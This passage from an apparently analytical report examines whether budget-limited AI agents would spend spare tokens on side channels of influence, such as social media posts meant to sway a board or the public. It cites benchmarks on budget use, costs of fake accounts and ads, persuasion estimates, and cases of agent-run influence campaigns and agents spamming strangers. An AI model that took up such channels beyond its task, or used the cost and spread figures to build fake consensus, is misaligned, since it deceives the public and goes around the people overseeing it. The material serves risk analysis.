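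Success at the tasks was weakly correlated with the quality of these estimates (*r* ≈ 0.35), so each accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the other. On the search questions, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, but its ranges contained the true figure 36.5% of the time.

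In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

An agent that recognizes a setback late has few tokens left to try anything else. Suppose it has 10,000 tokens for a report that the directors are bound to reject. If it realizes this halfway through, it can still write ten posts of 500 tokens each, but after using 80% of the tokens it can write only four.

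Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run as soon as the model declares the task impossible would save 28% of the tokens in failed runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64% for GPT-5.2 Instant, with the other models in between. Success rates would fall by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the rule sometimes ends a run that would have succeeded. The models could therefore often tell that a task was hopeless when asked, even though they had carried on with it during the run. An operator who used the rule to end only the failing task, and not the whole run, would leave the agent more tokens for everything else, which might unintentionally make minor channels more attractive.

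### Choosing the options that help most

To compare a post with another round of work on the report, an agent has to predict how much each would help. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar choice, whether to use a tool. Six open models and GPT-5.5 answered the same questions without a tool, with a tool (web search or a calculator) every time, and with a free choice. Subtracting the score without the tool from the score with it gives how much the tool helped on each question.

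In one task, the models had to describe 500 things that people had mentioned in real chats. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without searching and 0.86 when it searched every time. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of the items and scored 0.85 again. With the best choices, it would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as it should have, but often for the wrong items. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated, because it comes from picking the better of two results afterward, and results vary from run to run.

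Some searches made answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described the colour sky blue accurately from memory. After a search returned pages about football clubs, it wrote mainly about Coventry City, and its accuracy score fell from 1 to 0.58. Its choices about when to search were still better than chance. In a version of the task with a different search engine, it searched for 46% of the items where searching helped and 20% of those where it didn't.

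Wu and colleagues then gave the open models a budget of $10,000 and a price per search. At $25, for example, they could afford 400 searches for the 500 items. Most of the models searched less as the price rose, but they regularly overspent, even when the prompt stated how many searches they had left. When they had to calculate this from the price and the number of searches so far, none of them kept to the budget. With very few searches, some models chose the most useful one, but their choices got much worse as they were allowed more. The models saw the items one at a time and couldn't know whether a better use for a search was still to come, which explains some of the poor choices but not the overspending.

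The models seem to have more relevant information than they use. The researchers trained a small classifier to read a model's internal activity and predict whether it needed help with a question. For most of the open models, the classifier was more accurate than asking the model. Predicting whether the tool would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns. Similarly, an agent considering a post may detect that its report is weak without being able to predict whether a post would make up for it.

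In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues at Atlassian (2026) directly tested whether a larger budget makes an agent choose an option that was previously beyond its budget. Each action used a set number of budget units, for example 18 for a local search and 260 for an automated research tool. The team varied GPT-5.4's budget from too small for the route that used more units to more than enough for it. The share of runs in which GPT-5.4 took that route rose from 0% to only 3%. On 115 questions that needed the research tool, GPT-5.4 never used it, and on 45 of them it declined to answer.

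Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro erred in the opposite direction, going over budget 74% and 99% of the time on questions that a small search could answer. If an agent behaved like GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, its budget would not predict its behaviour well. An agent like GPT-5.4 might ignore a minor channel long after it had the budget to use it, while one like Gemini 2.5 Pro might keep trying small channels well past the point where they were worth using.

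### Paying to look before choosing

In rational inattention theory, an agent looks into a channel only if what it might learn is worth the effort. Early tests found little sign of this in some language models. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which a player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can reveal hidden numbers for 2 points each. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

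GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without revealing anything and scored 147 points. GPT-4o Mini revealed a lot, often what looked like whole rows or columns, and scored 143, so it would have done better by guessing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 163, close to the human score of 161. All of these models are now old, but even among them, the stronger ones chose what to reveal more sensibly.

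When the game offered a default basket, four models earned the same amount, 179.54 points, presumably because they accepted it every time. The default was usually a good basket, so this worked well. But the identical scores suggest that a model can accept a ready-made option instead of doing its own search. An agent whose instructions mention a social network might post there without checking whether anyone relevant reads it.

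*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) also tested old models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Before choosing between a safe option and a risky one, a model could open at most two, three or four of seven information cards. The models nearly always opened as many as they could, averaging 3.98 to 4.00 when the limit was four. This fits exploitation, but it also fits neglect, because there was no penalty for opening cards.

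*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, a 2026 paper on training environments for agents, describes two runs in which a model could spend points to inspect up to 14 options before picking one. An untrained model and a trained version of it both found the best option, worth 93.29 points, within the first few inspections. The untrained model inspected all 14, spending 134 points and finishing with a loss of 40.71. The trained version stopped after eight inspections, having spent 27 points, and finished with 66.29. Its reasoning was that another inspection would be worthwhile only if it revealed an option far better than 93.29, which was unlikely.

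The untrained model inspected everything, even though most inspections brought a net loss that an exhaustive optimizer would have avoided. In another task from the same paper, training led the model to inspect more before buying. The untrained model spent most of its budget before it had seen all eight items, and then couldn't afford the valuable one. The trained model checked all eight first and then planned its purchases. The paper uses these single examples as illustrations, so they show that training can produce such behaviour but not how often it does.

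### Unspent budgets and what changes them

Some agents stop with most of their budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard research questions and a limit on web searches. It averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It stopped because it rated its answer good enough or because it was stuck, yet it was right only 12.6% of the time. It behaved like a satisficer that can't detect whether it has reached its target. Such an agent would leave minor channels of influence alone even if it had plenty of tokens left and its report was unconvincing.

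The researchers changed this by adding a Budget Tracker, a message after each search that showed how many searches the agent had used and how many remained, and reminded it to make the best use of them. With the tracker and a limit of 10 searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, matching its result with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at 31% lower cost. With larger budgets, the agent with the tracker kept improving after the ordinary agent had levelled off. The tracker also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, though all three models are now old.

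The reminder may account for part of the improvement, since it urges the agent to do well besides showing it the numbers. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) criticizes cost-aware evaluations more broadly for not randomizing the budget or whether the agent is told about it. Whatever the reason for the improvement, displaying the budget to an agent that has finished its report with thousands of tokens left could also prompt it to find a use for them, such as writing a post.

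Training on correct answers alone can lead models to save some effort. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, models shifted from checking pairs of variables to eliminating many pairs at once, and the shift depended on how much elimination would achieve. Suppose there are 16 variables, which make 120 pairs, and eight of them are switched on in a trial with a positive outcome. If the outcome requires both variables in the pair to be on, the trial rules out 92 pairs. If it requires exactly one to be on, the trial rules out only 56. In the second kind of puzzle, the Qwen models hardly ever used elimination, and the DeepSeek models used it less than in other puzzles. But nothing limited how much the models could write, and they wrote more as the puzzles grew.

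In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3.5 models on office-style computer tasks and a simple grid world. The prompt stated the total and remaining budget every turn, but untrained models still struggled to finish within it. Training with a penalty for overspending improved this substantially, and by more than training on task success alone. The trained agents adjusted to the difficulty of the task and to budgets they had never seen, and those with a limit on steps also did better on a new set of tasks.

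The penalty for overspending affects what an agent learns. One scheme gave no reward to any run that went over budget, so an agent that had already overspent lost nothing more by continuing. Another gave such runs a reward of −1 even if they succeeded, which made failing within budget better than succeeding over it. That scheme generally produced the agents that kept to their budgets most reliably. An agent trained this way should be quicker to abandon a post that might put it over budget. But the penalty applies only to overspending, so it gives the agent no reason to save tokens when a post fits within the budget.

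Developers can also build the weighing of options into the software around a model. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta in which a controller reviews progress, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the work. On a test of rebuilding software, with up to 1,200 model calls, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with this controller and 63.7% when it chose each step directly. The system kept improving with larger budgets after direct control had levelled off, but the extra deliberation could hurt performance when the budget was small.

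The controller lists possible steps without seeing the remaining budget, so that the list can include valuable ideas that would use much of that budget. Listing steps this way would make an agent less likely to overlook a minor channel of influence. The next stage might still reject the channel, but a person reading the record could see that the agent had considered it.

### The newest models

The models tested in *R³-Bench* and *BAGEN* are older than the current leading models, which have fewer results. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated world where its investigations used up a limited number of actions. When it had 600 actions instead of the usual 200, it kept producing new evidence until action 316 and gathered the evidence for an average of 11.2 discoveries instead of 8.8. The task differs from web research, but Fable 5.1 made much more use of a larger budget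 than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If that holds more widely, newer agents will be less likely to leave minor channels unused just because they stop early.

AI agents may still drop optional work when they have less compute for thinking. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) measured how well models design experiments and estimate the uncertainty in their results. At its default setting, Fable wrote a median of 21,000 tokens per task, and its stated ranges contained the true value 99% of the time. At its low-effort setting, it wrote 2,800 tokens and its ranges contained the true value 80% of the time. It also diagnosed problems less often and rarely ran short experiments. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with 3,300 tokens. A budget that forces one leading model to skip its side checks may therefore be ample for another.

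*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) let agents buy data from sellers while they answered research questions. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the best answers. It spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.20 on its own computation, over 300 times as much. GPT-6 Luna, a far cheaper model, spent more on data, $0.0107, but only $0.0150 on computation. The figures don't show whether Fable 5.2 would have gained by buying more data. They do suggest that where access to minor channels is almost free, the cost of deciding whether to use them would limit a strong agent's use. Fable 5.2 could save far more by thinking less about its purchases than by making fewer of them, and an agent with similar costs might spend more on deciding whether to post than on posting.

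## What a social media post costs and what it achieves

The earlier examples used invented numbers, with a post taking 500 tokens to write and adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of adoption. Market prices and experiments give a better idea of whether posting is a minor channel.

### What a post costs

A 500-token post costs only 2 cents to write at Claude Fable 5.2's output price, and a fortieth of a cent at GPT-6 Luna's. Thinking about the post can cost more than writing it, since 10,000 tokens of thought beforehand would raise Fable 5.2's total to 42 cents.

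The agent also needs an account. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors sell access to numbers that receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and buyers must show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At 21%, a working account takes about five attempts and costs $1.24 at the average American price.

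Platforms then remove many of the accounts. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report from a NATO research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought likes, comments, shares and views for their own non-political posts. They identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this activity and checked on them five weeks later. The platforms had removed 50.4% on average, compared with 13% in 2024, but the rate ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. X removed 82%. If X removes accounts at a steady rate, one lasts about three weeks on average. An agent that always wanted one open would then need about 18 a year, which would cost less than $2 at the average price of $0.10 for an X account. The accounts in the study were crude spam bots, so a more careful account might last longer. Each removal also wipes out any following the account had built up,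 which is a bigger loss than the cost of replacing it.

Getting real people to see the post is the expensive part. About ten euros buys 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, according to the University of Cambridge, but bots can't be persuaded to support a proposal. Fake activity helps only if it leads the platform to show the post to more people, or leads readers to think the proposal is popular. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives prices for showing people YouTube adverts they can't skip. These cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views according to Google's data, while political practitioners estimated $50 from their experience of the 2024 American election.

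| Cost of one post that reaches 1,000 people | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $0.00025 | $0.02 |
| New account | $0.10 | $1.24 |
| Audience | $2.70 | $50 |

The audience accounts for over 95% of the total cost in both columns, even though the total for a single post includes the full cost of a new account. Cheaper tokens therefore barely reduce the cost of a paid post. An agent that doesn't advertise has to attract readers some other way, usually by posting for months before anyone notices.

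### What a message does to a reader

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Other participants only read a 200-word message written by a model, which is the closest these experiments come to a social media post.

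Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further on a 100-point scale than reading its message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). The message alone therefore moved readers by about 7 points. That is a lot for 200 words, but the participants had signed up for a study and had nothing else on the screen to look at.

A short post also lacks much of what makes AI persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, models changed more minds when they made more factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found the same pattern when they compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive than every group. But when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human typing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation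 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Fading matters little to an agent that posts the day before the directors vote, but a lot to one that wants to shift public opinion before next year's election.

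Field evidence is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade by posting. The best-known case is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which Gregory Eady and colleagues studied in 2023. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study as finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The study could have missed a small effect, and people, not AI, wrote the posts. But the case shows that a campaign can publish many posts without reaching many readers.

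Conversations are more persuasive than posts, but few people agree to have one. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on adverts inviting Facebook and Instagram users to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents paid for computation. Conversations also use tokens for every person reached, whereas a post uses the same number however many people read it. An agent that is short of compute should therefore use posts to reach a large public and conversations to persuade a dozen directors.

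### The cost of changing one opinion

A rough estimate needs three inputs.

The first is the lasting effect on someone who pays attention. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a persuasive video or chatbot conversation immediately raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which 5 remained about a month later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 data, a written message has roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. If that effect fades at the same rate, the lasting effect of a written message is about 3.4 points.

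The second input is the share of this effect that remains outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate it for unskippable YouTube adverts. The median estimate was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

The third is the price of an audience, for which the estimate uses the advertising prices above.

| | Low cost | Middle | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 views | $2.70 | $8.10 | $50 |
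| Lasting effect on an attentive reader | 3.4 points | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Share that survives outside a survey | 60% | 14% | 1% |
| Opinions changed per 1,000 views | 20 | 4.8 | 0.34 |
| Cost per changed opinion | $0.13 | $1.70 | $147 |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, mostly because the experts disagreed widely. The true cost is probably above the middle figure, because the experts had in mind adverts that people can't skip, whereas they can scroll past a post. The calculation also treats every view as a new person, but the Russian campaign kept reaching the same few people. If the opinion has to last most of a year instead of a month, the 2026 follow-up suggests multiplying the cost by about 2.6.

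Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $100 with adverts and $48 to $74 with chatbots. But they assumed that adverts keep only 1% of their survey effect and that chatbots keep all of it, and they acknowledge that this may favour chatbots. If adverts instead keep 14%, the median, their cost falls to about $7 per persuaded voter, well below the chatbot's. They didn't test posts, but they mention that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than either.

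For $1.70, an agent could instead buy about 42,500 output tokens from Fable 5.2, enough for 85 rounds of 500 tokens on its report. Whether posting is worth the money depends on whose opinion it changes. In an election, every voter counts equally, and $1.70 a voter would compare well with ordinary campaigning, so posting would not be a minor channel. For the agent with a proposal before a board, strangers' opinions hardly matter, so posting is a minor channel however cheap it gets, unless a director happens to read the post.

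### Why the typical post is misleading

The estimate assumes that the agent buys views at a steady price, but the reach of unpaid posts is much less predictable. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. As an extreme example, PBS's *AI content supercharges confusion and spreads misleading information, critics warn* describes AI-made videos, including one of rabbits on a trampoline, that have each had hundreds of millions of views.

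Limited attention is enough to make most posts disappear quickly while a few spread widely. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) shows this by simulating a network in which each user sees a feed with room for only a few messages, and either posts something new or reposts something from the feed.

Suppose that 99% of an agent's posts reach 20 people and 1% reach 20,000. These numbers are invented, but the skew is realistic. The average post then reaches 220 people, 11 times as many as the typical one, and the 1% that spread account for 91% of all views. An agent that judged the channel by a typical post would badly undervalue it. A short trial doesn't help much, because there is a 90% chance that none of the first ten posts will spread, and the agent might then reasonably give up.

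The chance that at least one post spreads is 63% with a hundred posts and 95% with three hundred. Writing a hundred with Fable 5.2 costs $2 and brings 22,000 views on average, so 1,000 views cost about 9 cents, a thirtieth of the lowest advertising price. An agent with spare tokens and no money could therefore find unpaid posts worthwhile, if it can tolerate a long run of failures.

More posts make success more likely, but they don't raise the average return per post, and may lower it if the posts compete for the same followers. The risk of exposure also grows with each post. If each one has a 1% chance of exposing the agent, a hundred posts give it a 63% chance of getting caught, the same as its chance of at least one success.

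In the search theories discussed earlier, a small chance of a large payoff makes a channel worth investigating because the agent can learn more before it acts. But nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a post will spread. The agent has to post to find out, as Sims's prospector has to drill. The large payoff then counts only in proportion to its probability, and for the agent with a proposal before the board, 20,000 views from strangers aren't a large payoff anyway.

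### Posts that matter without changing a reader's mind

A post can affect what people notice even if it doesn't persuade them. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, model influence campaigns as contests over the prominence of ideas. Each idea *i* has a strength *s*ᵢ, which posts can increase, and its prominence is its share of the total:

*z*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ

If every post adds the same strength, the value of a post depends on how crowded the topic is. If 10 of the 50 posts in a staff forum support the proposal, ten more would raise the supportive share from 20% to 33%. On a network with 50,000 posts about the organization, 10,000 of them supportive, the same ten posts would raise the share by less than 0.02 percentage points. An agent might therefore ignore a large public network but still use tokens to post in a small forum.

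The same formula also applies to drowning out an idea. Before the 2022 Winter Olympics, accounts affiliated with China posted tens of thousands of unrelated messages under a hashtag that activists were using to discuss the persecution of the Uyghurs. Linvill and Warren think the aim was to make the activists' posts harder to find. This required many posts, but they didn't have to convince anyone.

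Some readers of social media posts are now AI systems. If a director asks an assistant what staff think of the proposal, the assistant may read in full a post that the director would have scrolled past, and that one reading could matter more than a thousand ordinary views.

There is some evidence that AI readers follow the crowd. Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study by Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues. They gave five language models two tasks from earlier experiments with people, judging energy policies and deciding whether to switch to a new messaging app, and told the models what others had chosen. The models generally needed fewer examples than human participants did before they went along. The researchers then simulated 18 friendship networks based on data from American teenagers, and found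 that a behaviour spread further as AI agents replaced more of the people. However, the models answered structured questions and never encountered posts on a real platform.

These readers seem to be influenced more by how many others hold a view than by any single message. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which networked models tended to change their position once enough of their neighbours disagreed. Early signals can also reinforce themselves. In the experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose items from a shared catalogue, and their recommendations became the popularity counts that later agents saw. A few early posts could have a similar effect if many assistants consult the same forum and then add to it.

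Posts can also enter the training data of later models. Schroeder and colleagues point to a network of pro-Kremlin websites that repeats the same articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that they are mainly meant to be collected for AI training. Researcher Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check, a fact-checking outlet, that a claim becomes a fact for AI systems "if something is repeated enough in the data".

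This route takes many posts and a long wait. One post is a tiny part of a training set, and it can have no effect until a developer trains a new model on it, by which time the directors will have voted. An agent with a task to finish this month has no reason to bother, but one with goals that stretch over years might, particularly on an obscure subject about which little else has been written.

### Does a larger supply of posts matter?

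Cheap writing makes it possible to produce many more posts, but many researchers doubt that this would change much. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few. A small group of highly engaged, often strongly partisan users reads most of them. More stories wouldn't give anyone more time to read, and reaching people already costs more than producing the text.

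The blogger Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a million imitators of one prolific writer against Covid vaccines wouldn't change how much of this material reaches people, because that writer already produces more than most people will ever read. The imitators could tailor the arguments to different audiences, but he expects the benefit to shrink after the first ten or so versions. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results support this, since giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point of persuasion on average. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly concludes that recent AI helps groups with few resources produce content, but that lasting changes in public opinion remain difficult.

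Simon, Altay and Mercier write about falsehoods in rich democracies, and an agent promoting a proposal might post nothing false. Their point about attention still applies to such an agent, though less when its readers are AIs, which can read far more text than people can.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that coordinated agents could do something that separate posts can't. They describe a swarm of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, share a goal and adapt to how people respond. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so a few hundred accounts that appear independent could create a false impression of consensus. Schroeder and colleagues expect any harm to depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes such swarms from simpler operations in which people direct a set of fake personas.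 The reply is strongest for agents that do adapt without waiting for instructions.

Swarms could also learn what spreads, which matters more than learning what persuades if reach varies as much as Tappin describes. But this takes many posts, because few of them spread. By the usual statistical standards, an agent needs about 2,300 posts in each style to distinguish one that spreads 2% of the time from one that spreads 1% of the time. Writing them takes 2.3 million tokens. A large swarm could run this test in a day, but a single agent with one account would probably never learn which style spreads more.

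Lou and colleagues' simulation gives the reply some support. They added bots that spread low-quality messages and varied how many of them people followed. The average quality of circulating messages dropped abruptly once people followed about 1% of the bots. Beyond that point, bots with followers scattered across the network did more damage than bots that concentrated on popular users. The simulation measured message quality, not opinions, and assumed the bots already had followers. In practice, winning followers takes most of the effort, so the sceptics' point about attention still applies at that earlier stage.

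If thresholds like this exist on real networks, they also change the budget calculation, which assumed that the first unit spent on a channel brings the highest return. When a channel works by creating an impression of consensus, the first few accounts achieve almost nothing, and the return rises only as their number approaches the threshold. An agent with a small budget should then avoid the channel, and one with a large budget should either avoid it or commit heavily. Making only a few posts would make sense only as a test, or in a forum small enough for ten posts to stand out.

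## What AI agents have done on social media and beyond their instructions

AI agents already run networks of social media accounts. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, described several that operated during 2026. People ordered these campaigns, so they show how much of the work agents can do, but not whether an agent with a different job would take up such work unasked. Agents with vaguer goals, and one that attacked a software developer on its blog, are better evidence of that.

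### Campaigns that people ordered

According to US officials and security researchers, the operators built the agents on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted false claims about politics and coordinated their messages, with little human help. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to the state and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. Frenkel and colleagues describe the campaigns as crude. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop models from opening fake accounts, so the agents' behaviour is poor evidence of what the same models would do with the safeguards in place.

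The Iranian campaign is the easiest to check, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had apparently described the same network three weeks earlier. In both descriptions, accounts posing as Americans in major cities shared memes, criticized Republicans and tagged journalists and politicians, and nearly 80,000 people followed them. But Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) counts only 35 accounts in this network and describes them using AI only to generate some of the content. Both descriptions could be right, since Meta sees the posts but not necessarily the software that produced them. Still, the claim that agents handled every stage comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

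Elsewhere in its report, Meta describes automated systems that need "minimal human intervention per unit of output". A system can fit that description even if a person chose its target and message. For example, if someone spends an hour setting up a system that then writes 10,000 comments, that is about a third of a second of human work per comment.

The Iranian network's operators also wrote to prominent political figures and news outlets to propose making content together. A single collaboration might have reached more people than all 35 accounts, but nobody accepted, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Meta told Axios that the campaign had "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement. So the campaign tried a large channel as well as many small ones, but we can't tell whether an agent or a person decided on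 that mix.

Meta's figures for four of the networks it removed suggest that heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee an audience:

| Network | Reported use of AI | Instagram accounts removed | Instagram followers | Followers per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the United States | Some of the content | 31 | 79,400 | 2,600 |
| Israel, for hire | Automated comments | 1,044 | 248,000 | 240 |
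| Russia, with a fake think tank | Photos, videos and biographies of invented people | 8 | 200 | 25 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | News articles | 16 | 500 | 30 |

The Israeli network had 34 times as many Instagram accounts as the Iranian one but only about three times as many followers, partly because many of its accounts existed only to comment on the posts of a few main accounts so that Instagram would show those posts to more people. Such a comment achieves almost nothing alone, but it can be worth writing because it helps a larger channel. Counting the network's actions would therefore overstate how much it relied on minor channels.

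Frenkel and colleagues report, citing a US security official, that in a separate campaign, the Israeli company IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts and commented on the coming Israeli election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, disputes this. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) quotes him as saying that IntelEye was doing defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models. He says the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked, and the agents' comments had little success.

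The disagreement about who obtained the accounts matters for the budget calculation. If the agents opened them, they also did the set-up work that can keep an agent with a small budget from using a minor channel. If the company bought them beforehand, the agents only had to write. Posting on both sides of an election fits a test, as Sellek describes, but it also fits an attempt to inflame an argument, so the goal can't be determined from the posts alone. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still an open question whether campaigns like these change opinions.

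### Agents that have to pay for their own tokens

A better test would give agents a goal and let them choose the channels. The closest example outside a laboratory is iLands, a platform where people create agents that look for paid work. In its launch announcement, iLands (2026) described agents that keep their earnings and absorb their losses. An agent can spend its earnings on more tokens, so it has a limited budget and a reason to look for income wherever it can.

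By September 2026, these agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics around the world. They offered to check an article's facts for $20, to describe what was visible on street-view maps, or to explain what an AI agent is. Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received more than a dozen such emails in three days. In the first, which he describes in *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), an agent pointed out a myth he had repeated on his website's error page. The agent had evidently used some tokens to read his site before writing to him.

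Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, told the news site 404 Media that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all mentioned his research, and most asked for money in some way. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologized to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails" (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Tang has an interest in saying this, and the platform supplied the goal by linking an agent's tokens to its income. But if he is right, the agents chose the recipients and the pitches.

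Writing to strangers can be a sensible use of a small budget even if almost nobody replies. Suppose an agent emails strangers to find a $20 job, using 10,000 tokens to research and plan each email and 500 to write it. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, each email costs 42 cents, so the agent breaks even if one in 48 leads to a job. At GPT-6 Luna's price, it needs only one job from about 3,800 emails. These figures ignore the tokens needed to do the job. The same channel can therefore be worthwhile for an agent running on a cheap model but not for one running on an expensive model.

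However, the iLands agents may not have reached even the lower of these rates. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an email in which an agent called Yun reported no orders in 26 days for the service it had listed on the platform. Yun also wrote that it had spent two weeks pitching to outlets elsewhere. One email had bounced, and another outlet had a policy against AI-written submissions, so Yun didn't pitch to it.

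If that is true, Yun's behaviour fits the theory well. After its main channel failed, it tried others, and it dropped one of them when a quick check showed that a pitch would be useless. But the email was a sales pitch, and a language model can easily invent a story of hardship because its training data contains so many. The email also called the search for work a "survival mechanic", which could describe the agent's budget or could be an imitation of how people write when they need money.

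Other emails are harder to explain as careful budgeting. A few of those to Sebo only asked for his views, for example on whether an AI needs a body, and brought the agent no closer to earning anything. They might have been a first step towards asking for money, but it is at least as likely that the models were doing what they had learned to do when they have an email account and can write to a stranger with interesting opinions.

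The flood also shows how copies of an agent can share a risk. All the emails Smith received came from the same domain, so if mail providers block it, every agent loses the channel. Tang's planned remedies included limits on how often agents can write and a check for several agents contacting the same person. A single agent looking after all the copies would have had reason to adopt these controls itself.

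How much effort the agents put into social media is unknown. According to Tangermann, the company boasted in August that more than 700 of its agents had their own X accounts. But iLands promotes connections to social networks as a feature, so an agent with an account may not have sought one out, and the figure doesn't show how often the agents posted. Emails dominate the press coverage because journalists received them. An agent could have posted on X far more often than it sent emails without those journalists noticing.

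### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network that opened early in 2026, was made for AI agents to post on. People could read it but were not supposed to post. By early February, the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, according to ABC News' *An AI-only social network now has more than 1.6M 'users'* (2026).

That number is a poor measure of how many agents took up posting. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million of the claimed agents, or 88 agents per person, and that anyone could register thousands more with a simple script. People also wrote some of the posts. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a huge amount of human activity on the site posing as interesting AI behaviour.

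Even the genuine posts are weak evidence about minor channels. A person who sends an agent to a social network has told it to socialize, so it spends nearly all its effort there reading and posting, whatever it would have chosen to do. Most posts on Moltbook also had no outcome to influence. Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor of digital economy in Australia, sent his own bot and found the conversations dull and predictable, full of existential questions and joke religions. Imitation explains these conversations better than a hidden purpose does, since models are trained on many online discussions, including stories about what AIs would say to each other.

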